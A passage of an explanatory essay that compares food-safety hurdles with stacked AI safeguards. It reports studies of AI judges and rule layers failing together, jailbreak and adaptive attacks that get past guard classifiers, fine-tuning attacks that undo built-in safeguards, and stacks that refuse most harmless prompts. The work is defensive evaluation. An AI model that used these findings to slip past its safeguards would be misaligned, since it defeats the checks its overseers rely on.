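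Customers reported that cans of the aspartame version had swollen, a sign that something inside was producing gas. The manufacturer suspected yeast and began adding a preservative, potassium sorbate, to the mixture in October 1988. The cans it had made in July did not contain the preservative. The dairy received 36 of them in November and stored them at room temperature.

Yoghurt has its own hurdles, acidity and refrigeration, which can stop *C. botulinum* from growing but do little about toxin already present. The toxin was roughly 50 times as concentrated in a swollen can of conserve as in the yoghurt, which suggests that it formed in the can. Investigators also found it in one patient and in all 17 cartons they tested from the implicated batch. They did not run a case-control study, because the illness was too severe to delay action. Two patients had eaten only another company's yoghurt,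 which tested negative, and their illness remains unexplained.

The authorities withdrew the yoghurt, recalled the conserve and warned the public, and nobody developed symptoms after 13 June. The Department of Health then advised local inspectors to assess every process in their districts, such as canning, that packaged food without air.

More recent British guidance shows how much a heat treatment depends on the hurdles used with it. ACMSF's *Report on Botulinum Neurotoxin-Producing Clostridia* (2023), from a government advisory committee, lists the controls for chilled foods with a shelf life of more than ten days. Besides refrigeration, a producer can use ten minutes at 90°C, a pH of 5.0 or less, at least 3.5% salt in the food's water, or a water activity of 0.97 or less. A combination of milder measures is also acceptable if the producer can show that it consistently prevents growth and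 toxin production.

The hazelnut conserve received at least as much heat as the guidance for chilled foods recommends. But that guidance is aimed at a group of *C. botulinum* that can grow in the cold, and the yoghurt contained a different group, which has more heat-resistant spores but cannot grow in a refrigerator. The heating might have been adequate for a refrigerated conserve, but the cans were stored at room temperature.

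Two *Salmonella* outbreaks in the United States in 2021 involved dried meats. Italian-style meats sickened 40 people, and FSIS concluded that a recipe with less salt may have contributed. Salami sticks sickened another 34. Both producers had met their targets for degree-hours, drying time and final water activity. Those targets protect against staphylococci, a parasitic worm and spoilage in storage, but neither producer had validated that its process reduced *Salmonella* by 5 logs.

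An AI developer could lose a safeguard the same way the conserve manufacturer did. Engineers might shorten a model's standard instructions to save money and remove a sentence that had been preventing some harmful answers. They would have no reason to treat the change as a safety decision unless they knew what the sentence did.

### The safety record

Outbreaks from these meats are rare. Silverman counted about eight US outbreaks in the 50 years to 2020 from fermented, salt-cured and dried products that rely on several hurdles. The FSIS guideline lists seven US outbreaks of *Salmonella* or *E. coli* O157:H7 since 1982, including the two in 2021.

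| Year | Product | People ill | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Basturma (dried beef) | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1994 | Salami | 23 | Under-processing |
| 1995 | Lebanon bologna | 26 | Under-processing |
| 2010 | Salami-type meats and cured pork | 272 | Contaminated pepper |
| 2011 | Lebanon bologna | 14 | Under-processing |
| 2021 | Italian-style meats | 40 | Under-processing |
| 2021 | Salami sticks | 34 | Under-processing |

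These outbreaks made at least 409 people ill in four decades, and the contaminated pepper caused two-thirds of those illnesses. "Under-processing" covers both producers who broke no rule and producers whose evidence did not fit their process, so it does not mean that someone skipped a step. Europe had five outbreaks from similar meats between 2018 and 2020.

Routine tests give a contamination rate rather than just a count. Between 2010 and 2018, FSIS found *Salmonella* in 12 of 12,684 samples of ready-to-eat fermented or dried meat, or 0.09%, compared with 0.05% for other ready-to-eat meat and poultry. *Listeria* was slightly less common in the fermented and dried products, at 0.23% compared with 0.32%. By this measure, foods that rely on several mild hurdles are about as clean as other ready-to-eat meats, many of which are cooked.

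The record for botulism is also good. ACMSF describes foodborne botulism as very rare. It found that known controls and correct storage would have prevented the incidents of the past 30 years with an identified cause. The most common cause was storage at the wrong temperature.

### What outbreak records leave out

Nothing in these investigations suggests that the microbes had adapted to the hurdles in the food. *E. coli* O157:H7 had already survived the salami process in an experiment, and *C. botulinum* spores survive boiling water. But outbreak investigators are trying to find the food and stop people eating it, so their work isn't designed to detect adaptation, which would require comparing the bacteria with their ancestors.

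Many failures are never recognised as outbreaks. The CDC report estimates that *E. coli* O157:H7 caused at least 20,000 illnesses a year in the United States in the mid-1990s, but the clusters recognised in 1993 and 1994 involved about 1,300 people, or roughly 3% of the estimated illnesses in those two years. Washington State had required laboratories to report the infection since 1987, which helped officials notice the salami outbreak. In early 1995, 18 states still did not require reporting. In British Columbia, investigators linked five early cases to the salami only in retrospect, when the DNA patterns matched.

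Product testing can miss rare contamination in foods protected by combined hurdles. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tested more than 10,000 samples of fermented sausage for *E. coli* O157:H7 between 1994 and 2011 and found none, yet an outbreak in 2011 was linked to Lebanon bologna, a fermented sausage. Even with no positives in 10,000 random samples, the true rate could be as high as about three in 10,000. FSIS stopped the tests because none had been positive, but it acknowledges that it had not sampled often enough to catch rare, intermittent problems.

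Successes are even harder to count, because factories rarely know how many batches started with dangerous bacteria and became safe because of the hurdles. Without that number, no one can calculate a failure rate from the eight outbreaks. If only one batch in 1,000 starts with contaminated meat, a producer whose hurdles would not stop the bacteria could still make 999 safe batches, the same record as a producer whose hurdles work.

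## Measurements of whether stacked AI safeguards fail together

Long before AI developers did, software engineers measured whether supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the experiment mentioned earlier. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

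Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Other joint failures came from mistakes with no obvious connection. Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these faults were sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Two AI safeguards could likewise miss the same request because of different flaws.

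Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The AI systems came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, yet many of the faulty programs failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among three programs, which corrects a mistake only when one program makes it alone, cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs averaged about 173 failures.

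### One rule layer and four AI judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang ran a similar test on safeguards for AI agents, which do tasks by running commands on a computer. The safeguards check each action before the agent takes it. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous, such as copying out private data or destroying files. One layer was a set of rules that look for fixed patterns in a command's text. The other four, called judges, were general-purpose AI models that decide whether an action should go ahead. Three came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

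Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, about six actions (1.1%) would have gotten past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. The rule layer alone missed about 13%. Seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and one of these two judges, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers of average strength that would let through the same share:

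multiplication-equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ average of log(miss rate) over the layers

Two layers score 2 if they fail independently, and 1 if they are equally strong and always fail together. The two judges score log(0.052) ÷ log(0.105), or 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have added.

Every pair of judges scored about 1.2 to 1.4, while the rule layer paired with any one judge scored about 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together scored only 1.65. In these figures, an action counts as missed if a layer sent it to a human for review instead of blocking it.

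Whether review counts as a catch greatly affects the result for the OpenAI judge, which sent 47 of the dangerous actions to review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewers stop all of them and 9.8% if they stop none. Yang had no human reviewers, so the study doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions. In each case, counting review as a catch favoured the judge that sent its doubtful cases to review.

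Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on part of the collection, and it scored about 1.3 with each of the other four. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families had an average failure correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, their votes carried as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of the instructions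 or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than the evidence that judges fail together. It rests on only 7 to 14 joint misses per pair. Yang also formally tested whether any remaining association was small enough to ignore, but could not confirm this for any of the four pairs. The safest conclusion is that the rule layer's misses overlapped with the judges' misses far less than the judges' misses overlapped with one another.

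### Why a less accurate layer added more

Suppose a developer already has three of Yang's judges and can add one more layer, either the fourth judge or the rule layer. The fourth judge usually looks like the better choice on accuracy, because three of the four judges missed fewer dangerous actions than the rule layer did.

Yang tried this with each of the four possible sets of three judges. Across these sets, adding the remaining judge caught 22 actions that the three had missed, and adding the rule layer caught 86. These totals may count the same action more than once. Nineteen dangerous actions got past all four judges, and the rule layer stopped 17 of them.

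A layer can also become more accurate without improving the stack. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer, which lowered that layer's miss rate by a fifth when it was tested alone. The new rules caught only actions that the judges already stopped, so they made the rule layer more like the judges and the stack as a whole stopped nothing new.

A layer also needs to be reasonably effective. Yang tried a second set of rules that was very different from the judges but missed 86% of the dangerous actions, and it added only nine catches. The low dose of PAS in the tuberculosis trials was also too weak, although it attacked the bacteria differently from streptomycin.

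A developer therefore has to measure what a candidate layer catches among the cases the existing stack misses. This is easy with a fixed collection of test cases, and it requires no theory about why the layers differ.

### Commands the rules did not cover

The rule layer did well partly because its rules suited most of the test. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections, but 46 of 87 (53%) in the third. That collection dealt with cloud services, user identity management and automated software builds, areas where the standard rules had little coverage.

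Even if its failures are independent, a layer that misses half of what it checks can only halve what its partner misses. On one of the more familiar collections, every stack of the rule layer and a judge beat every stack of two judges. On the unfamiliar collection, a stack with the rule layer beat a stack of two judges in at most one of 12 comparisons. The judges did much better there than the rule layer, probably because a general-purpose model contains some information about cloud services even if nobody has written a rule about them.

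All three collections came from Yang's own project, so Yang also ran the layers on 558 risky commands collected by another team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Yang counted a warning as a miss, so some of these misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as dangerous. The rule layer also lost much of its advantage, because the overlap between its misses and the judges' was about halfway between independence and always failing together. The judges' misses still overlapped more with one another.

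How independent a rule layer and a judge are therefore depends on the cases, much as the value of a pair of hurdles depends on the microbe. A developer cannot look up a single figure that holds for all cases.

The overlap changed little between versions of a model, although the miss rates changed a lot. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to one judge, the company's service answered with a different version from the one requested, usually without warning. Yang noticed only because the records listed the version for every call, and then repeated the test with fixed versions. A newer version of one judge had missed 95 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while an older version missed 21 and raised 76. The way Yang ran the test also mattered, since the same older version had raised only 6 false alarms in an earlier run. Pairs of judges again had overlap scores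 of 1.2 to 1.4, and the rule layer paired with a judge scored 1.9 to 2.2.

A developer who validated a stack last month may thus be running a different one today, much as the Lebanon bologna producer relied on an experiment that did not match its smokehouse. Yang's results suggest that developers need to recheck the strength of each layer more often than the overlap between layers.

### Three questions about failing together

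Yang gave every layer the same actions, so "failing together" had a clear meaning. The meaning is less clear when an attacker rewrites the request for each layer, because no two layers receive the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it can then mean three different things, and they tested each one.

The experiment used the stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B described earlier. It included the added instruction, the garbled copies, a filter for unnatural text, a simpler check for odd strings of characters, and a guard classifier that judged both requests and answers. The other two were probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. An automated search tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests by varying how it presented them.

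| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker achieve the same harmful aims past each layer? | Attack each layer separately and compare which aims succeed | No pair of layers overlapped clearly more than two attacks on the unprotected model |
| Do two layers miss the same input? | Give the same 800 prompts to every layer | Four layers let nearly everything through |
| What gets through the assembled stack? | Attack all the layers at once | 2% of attempts with the guard classifier, 57% without it |

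The answer about harmful aims depends on a baseline, because the search involves chance and two runs against the same target do not succeed on exactly the same aims. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times on the model with no safeguards. It succeeded on about 74% of the aims, and the average correlation between two runs' results was 0.62. Because there were no safeguards, this correlation must have come from the model, the requests and the search.

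Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.03 above the baseline, and the three measurements behind the baseline differed from one another by up to 0.09. These correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

This result does not make the safeguards independent. It occurred mainly because most of them did hardly anything against this search. With any one of five safeguards in place, 72% to 75% of attempts succeeded, about the same as with none. Comparing attacks on two of these safeguards was therefore almost the same as comparing two attacks on the model with no safeguards.

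In the test with shared prompts, the text filter and one of the probes had a failure correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The guard classifier blocked 786.

A layer that blocks many prompts can be just as useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. The other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. Reporting that it stopped 64% of attacks would be accurate but would badly overstate its value.

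### What the assembled stack let through

The guard classifier provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six layers without it. Multiplying those layers' separate miss rates gives a predicted success rate of 14%. A more careful prediction is 47%, the share of aims that had succeeded against every one of the six layers in separate attacks. The actual success rate was 57%. The best of the six layers let through 65% of attempts by itself, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

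Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to layers affecting one another when they run together, but chance in the search could explain much of it. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of the aims, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67%, which is 7 points lower than either run even though there are no safeguards to interact. The gap was 7 to 9 points for the four pairs of layers that they attacked together. Counting only the aims that succeed in every separate test treats a chance failure of the search as protection, and the error can grow with each test. Attacking the assembled stack avoids this problem, whatever its cause.

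Adding weak layers can also make a system refuse many more harmless prompts. With the guard classifier as the only safeguard, 3% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 26% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With all seven layers, 2% of attacks succeeded, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the system refused 83% of those harmless prompts, well above the 60% expected from the separate tests. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to provoke false refusals, the system refused 35% with the guard classifier alone and all but two prompts with the full stack.

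On Llama-2, none of 300 attacks got through the full stack. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in both sets, so it provided protection mainly by making the model unusable. Even without safeguards, Llama-2 refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the thresholds of four of the layers to block only 1% of ordinary instructions. This setting seemed as mild as a food hurdle for ordinary instructions, but it was stricter on borderline requests. One of the probes set this way blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test.

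### Hard cases and shared weaknesses

Safeguards can fail together because some cases are hard for any safeguard, or because the safeguards share a weakness. If a request is so ambiguous that nobody could classify it reliably, another layer will not help much, and vetting the user may be a better use of the developer's money. If several AI judges miss the same kind of misuse, a layer that works differently may catch it.

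Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how hard each aim was by how often the search achieved it on the unprotected model. Controlling for this difficulty reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.59 to 0.17, a fall of 71%. The reduction was 83% when they used a statistical model to estimate difficulty from all the results together. On Llama-2, the reduction was only 34%. An aim counts as easy in this test if the model readily gives a harmful answer, which may have little to do with how easily a classifier would recognise the request.

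Yang measured difficulty by how many of the other layers missed the same action. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses between judges, depending on which layers Yang counted and how Yang treated human review. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about the right answer. By that measure, difficulty explained between 7% and 34% of the shortfall from what independent votes would have achieved, depending on the task and how finely Kohli graded difficulty.

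These percentages come from different tasks and are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other. They probably also depend on how each study measured difficulty. If a certain kind of case confuses all AI models but is easy for people, a measure based on other models' errors will count it as hard, while a measure based on human disagreement will not. The same errors could therefore look like the result of difficulty in one study and of a shared weakness in another.

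The 17 dangerous actions that passed all four of Yang's judges but not the rule layer are more informative. Simple pattern-matching stopped them, so they cannot have been hard for every kind of safeguard. This suggests that the judges shared a weakness that the rules did not have, though it does not show what that weakness was.

Yang tested whether judges fail together because some commands are disguised, for instance by encoding. About 65 of the 560 dangerous actions were disguised. Pairs of judges missed these together less often than they missed undisguised actions of equal difficulty. This result doesn't support the explanation, but no pair missed more than three disguised actions together, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

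Biologists identified the protein SigB as a source of shared resistance in *Listeria* by changing one gene at a time. An equivalent experiment for AI safeguards would change one part of the system at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed suspected that their safeguards might fail together because they all surround the same model. Testing this would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed, which they say their study was not designed to do.

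### A different kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the separate attacks with a different method, in which another AI model rewrites its requests after reading the target's answers. This method typically tried 24 versions of each request, compared with 720 in the automated search. The table shows the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B with one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | Automated search | Rewriting by an AI model |
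|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 72% | 24% |
| Garbled copies | 65% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

Most of the attack success rates fell, as expected with a thirtieth as many attempts, but the rate against the guard classifier rose from 3% to 19%. The classifier could recognise the automated search's prompts as attempts to get around the rules, whereas the rewriting model made the requests themselves look harmless.

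Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the rewriting attempts failed with the classifier in place. But 78% failed with no safeguard. This comparison may understate the classifier's effect because, at least in the automated search, attacks on a safeguard began with prompts already found by attacking the bare model. Even so, the classifier appeared to block almost every attempt in one attack but made little measurable difference against the other.

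The added instruction, by contrast, did nothing against the automated search, but only 7% of the rewriting attempts succeeded against it. A developer who had tested the safeguards with the search alone would have kept the classifier and dropped the instruction, which also causes many false refusals. A developer who had tested them only by rewriting might have kept the instruction and dropped the classifier.

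The filter for unnatural text is a more extreme case, because it blocked every prompt that contained a certain kind of artificial string and none of the fluent prompts from the search. The process used to make the 1994 salami had the same limitation, since it controlled staphylococci but not *E. coli* O157:H7.

The two methods gave similar results on overlap. The baseline for the rewriting attack was lower, at 0.30, but again no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded it. The methods gave different results on which layers were strong, whereas a developer who tests each layer only once would hope that the result holds across methods.

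### Comparing the two studies

Neither study tested the most useful kind of stack, in which capable layers work differently and remain different under attack. Yang's rule layer was capable and overlapped little with the judges, but nobody tried to get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their safeguards, but their simple text checks blocked so little that the results can't show whether such checks would complement a classifier. An attacker who learns which patterns a rule layer matches may be able to avoid them, so Yang's figures for a rule and a judge could be too optimistic against a determined attacker.

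The studies also cover different kinds of harm. Yang's layers check an agent's actions before it takes them, whether a user intended the harm or the agent made a mistake. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested requests for harmful answers, which is closer to misuse as AI developers define it. Their safeguards had to handle whole requests in ordinary language, where fixed patterns probably help less than they do with computer commands.

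The clearest weakness of the Alotaibi and Ahmed results is their age. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 both date from 2023 and were small even then. Developers' current models resist many more attacks, and their classifiers are better. The 57% success rate is therefore no guide to how often attacks succeed on a leading system in 2026. But Yang's judges were much newer and still missed many of the same cases, so better models have not eliminated overlapping failures.

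Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weak model because studying how safeguards fail requires some failures. On Llama-2, the search succeeded on about 15 of the 100 aims, and the three measurements of the baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. With so few successes, a few different outcomes can change the correlation greatly.

Testing whether safeguards fail together gets harder as they improve. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of Yang's 560 dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the expected number of joint misses is 0.06. If their failure correlation is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 41 times as high, but the expected number is still only about 2. A test of this size could therefore find no joint misses in either case. Even a test with 100,000 dangerous actions would produce only about ten joint misses if the layers failed independently.

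Food laboratories start with so many bacteria that enough survive to count. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because a computer generated the inputs at random and a trusted program supplied the right answers. AI developers can also generate harmful requests in bulk, but a thousand rewordings of the same request amount to fewer than a thousand separate tests, and a person or a program has to judge the answers.

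Judging whether a response is harmful is unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person check 618 responses, most of them doubtful cases. The person classed 494 as harmful, while the automated graders had classed 402 that way. That much disagreement hardly matters when comparing a safeguard that lets through 3% of attacks with one that lets through 74%. But if a developer is looking for ten joint failures among 100,000 requests, even a low error rate could produce more wrong labels than there are failures.

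## Tests in which attackers adapt to the whole stack

A fixed collection of jailbreaks can make safeguards look much stronger than they are, because nobody rewrites the ones that fail. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) ran fixed and adaptive attacks against Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier, while it protected the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two adaptive attacks are programs that use the model's response to revise a request, up to a fixed number of tries. The table shows the attack success rates.

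| Attack | No classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 26% | 3% |
| Jailbreaks written in advance | 26% | 8% |
| Adaptive (X-Teaming) | 50% | 40% |
| Adaptive (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 98% | 98% |

The adaptive attacks were stronger to begin with, so adaptation to the classifier does not explain the whole difference between the rows. But the classifier also helped less against them. It cut the success rate of direct requests by 89% and that of X-Teaming by a fifth, but barely reduced that of AutoDAN-Turbo. A more resistant main model made a bigger difference. Even without a classifier, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 30% of requests against GLM-5.2 and 19% against Kimi K3, two other recent models.

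### Combined defences for image classifiers

Years before chatbots had layered safeguards, researchers asked whether weak defences could combine into a strong one against adaptive attackers. They wanted to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, in ways a person may not notice, so that the classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combinations whose parts had done well against attackers unaware of the defences, and all three failed against an adaptive attacker.

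One combination, feature squeezing, classifies an image three times, once unaltered, once with fewer colours and once smoothed, and rejects it if the results differ too much. The two alterations should complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Warren He and colleagues still fooled it with every image they tried. On handwritten digits, they had to change the image 23% more than they did to beat colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, the combination was no harder to beat than colour reduction alone.

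Another combination added specialist classifiers to a general one, with each specialist covering labels that attacks tend to confuse. It also failed on every image, though the attacker had to change the images 81% more than for a single classifier.

The last combination used three detectors designed by separate teams and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling all three took changes about 60% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier, but they were still too small to see. Despite their separate origins, the detectors often failed on the same images. The detector by Feinman and colleagues missed 96% of the images designed to beat only the detector by Gong and colleagues, and 92% of those designed to beat only the one by Metzen and colleagues.

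He and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the classifier and its defences, which let the attacker calculate which change to each pixel would help most. Users of a hosted AI system usually see only its answers, so they have to rely more on trial and error.

Two or three defences may also be too few. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argued that weak defences do add up if there are many of them and they differ enough. Each defence was a classifier trained on images altered in a particular way, such as by rotation or compression, and the system combined the classifiers' answers by voting or averaging. They built 72 classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for colour photographs. The table shows how versions of the photograph system did against attackers who knew more and more about it.

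| What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the unprotected classifier | The system usually made fewer errors than two leading defences |
| That some defence existed, and its answers to queries | Attacks prepared on an imitation worked about a quarter less often than against the unprotected classifier |
| Some of the weak defences | Attacks succeeded more often the more defences the attacker knew |
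| Everything | 7% of altered images fooled the system if the changes had to be small, and 72% if they could be large |

The strongest of these attacks took 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack that ignored the defences, and distorted the images heavily. Meng and colleagues count this as a success because larger combinations were harder to attack. But 34 seconds of computing is not much. To save time, Meng's team had also built the attack on a fast one-step method, which He and colleagues had warned can fail where slower ones succeed. An attacker using a slower method might have needed less distortion.

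Meng and colleagues add that a detector caught about 90% of the altered digits from their attack with full knowledge. However, the attack was not designed to evade the detector. They had adapted the detector from one by Feinman and colleagues, which an adaptive attacker had already beaten.

Image classifiers have remained hard to defend since then. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that new defences often fell to existing attacks once those were tuned properly. It cites Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 2017 study, who judged that a decade of work had brought "limited progress". His judgement is about the whole field and is not a test of ATHENA, so dozens of very different defences might still do better, but a typical AI stack has only about five layers.

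Adaptation has a similar effect on safeguards for language models. In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline that had stopped every baseline attack on one set of requests. It let through 71% of those requests when they tailored the attack to the pipeline, and 33% when they prepared the attack without access to it.

If attackers can adapt to a stack, how much it protects depends on what adapting costs them.

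### Worse answers after a jailbreak

Bacteria that become resistant often grow more slowly. An attacker may face a similar drawback if a jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Any drop in quality is hard to measure with truly harmful requests, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

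Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics or biology questions, tried to get past the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

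The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so it does not confuse a poor answer with a refusal.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that share by 91%, to about 8%. Jailbreaks that rewrote the request heavily tended to do the most damage, while a few others barely reduced accuracy. In one example, a model gave a detailed explanation but arrived at 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20. Someone who needed the model's help might not notice such a mistake.

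The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards by rewording mathematics problems to mention weapons or crimes. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. To check that the strange wording had not caused the drop, they compared these answers with answers to the same problems reworded to mention unicorns and magic potions.

A loss of 26% is similar in size to the 18% to 35% slower growth of *Listeria* variants resistant to antimicrobial peptides. But slower growth compounds with every generation, whereas the loss from a jailbreak compounds only if the attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of a correct answer at each step from 100% to 74%. The chance of getting all ten right is then about 5%, unless the attacker can find and correct the mistakes.

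*Listeria* that evolved to grow fast again also lost their resistance, but Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak works and how much it reduces the model's accuracy, so an attacker can look for one that works often and reduces accuracy little. The loss of accuracy was also no smaller for larger models and no greater for harder problems.

All of these results come from harmless questions and models released in 2024, and the jailbreaks had to overcome only the models' own refusals. Getting past an input and an output classifier as well might make the answers even worse, but the experiment did not test this.

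### Safeguards that cover different attacks

Adapting is also harder if the attacker needs a different resource to beat each safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied two such safeguards. Both were built into the model itself because they were meant for models whose weights anyone can download.

One safeguard was to filter the training data by removing documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the total, and training models from scratch on the rest. The other was circuit-breaking, additional training that scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. The researchers attacked the models by training them further on dangerous biology, by giving them a passage that contained the answer, and by doing both.

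| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit-breaking | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplied passage | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Further training and supplied passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred. Circuit-breaking lost its effect quickly even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Unlike filtering, though, it stopped a model from using information in a supplied passage.

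The two safeguards therefore covered each other's weaknesses only against separate attacks. The combined attack probably works because further training undoes the circuit-breaking, and the passage then makes up for the missing knowledge. A developer who had tried the attacks one at a time would have seen the pair resist both and might have stopped testing.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third safeguard, training models on false information about the subject. They found no convincing evidence that this helped, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

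The further training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which O'Brien and colleagues admit is not very much. The attacker's main expense may be the training text. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 fairly harmless documents from a research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect text about real weapons to be harder to assemble. Giving the model a passage is easier, but someone who already has the passage could just read it, so the model adds less.

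Developers of hosted systems can prevent the combined attack by not letting users retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could even make use of the weakness of filtering by keeping sensitive biology in a separate database that only trusted users can consult through the model. This could reduce false refusals for vaccine researchers without giving the same help to everyone.

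The models in this study were small, and the researchers tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They had to drop many of the original questions because models could guess the answers; always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Filtering also seems better at removing factual knowledge than at preventing harmful behaviour. In other studies, models trained without abusive or other harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones.

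### Updating safeguards after a new jailbreak

Unlike a sausage maker, who cannot change the hurdles in a salami after selling it, the developer of a hosted AI system can change its safeguards within a day. This matters because an attacker who works through the layers one at a time relies on them staying the same.

Peng and colleagues tested how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack. They took six types of jailbreak, gave a language model one example of each, and had it write up to 1,000 imitations. They then trained an input classifier on the results. The training cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold. Much of this reduction came from the imitations, since an average of 12% of attacks succeeded without them, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The classifier refused only slightly more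 harmless requests than before.

However, the researchers had prepared the variants in advance, so none were written in response to the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updating works may find ways to exploit it.

Updates also depend on noticing what got through. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learns from requests unlike those it was trained on. In its tests, updated classifiers improved as each wave of new jailbreaks continued, though more slowly against complex attacks, while classifiers without updates did not improve. But a harmful request can look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Ming, Chen and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could lead to physical harm. Neither looked unusual enough to trigger an update, so the classifier learned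 nothing about them.

Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for the security company Sangfor, describe a system that has updated Sangfor's commercial classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat, and AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did all the work. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages.

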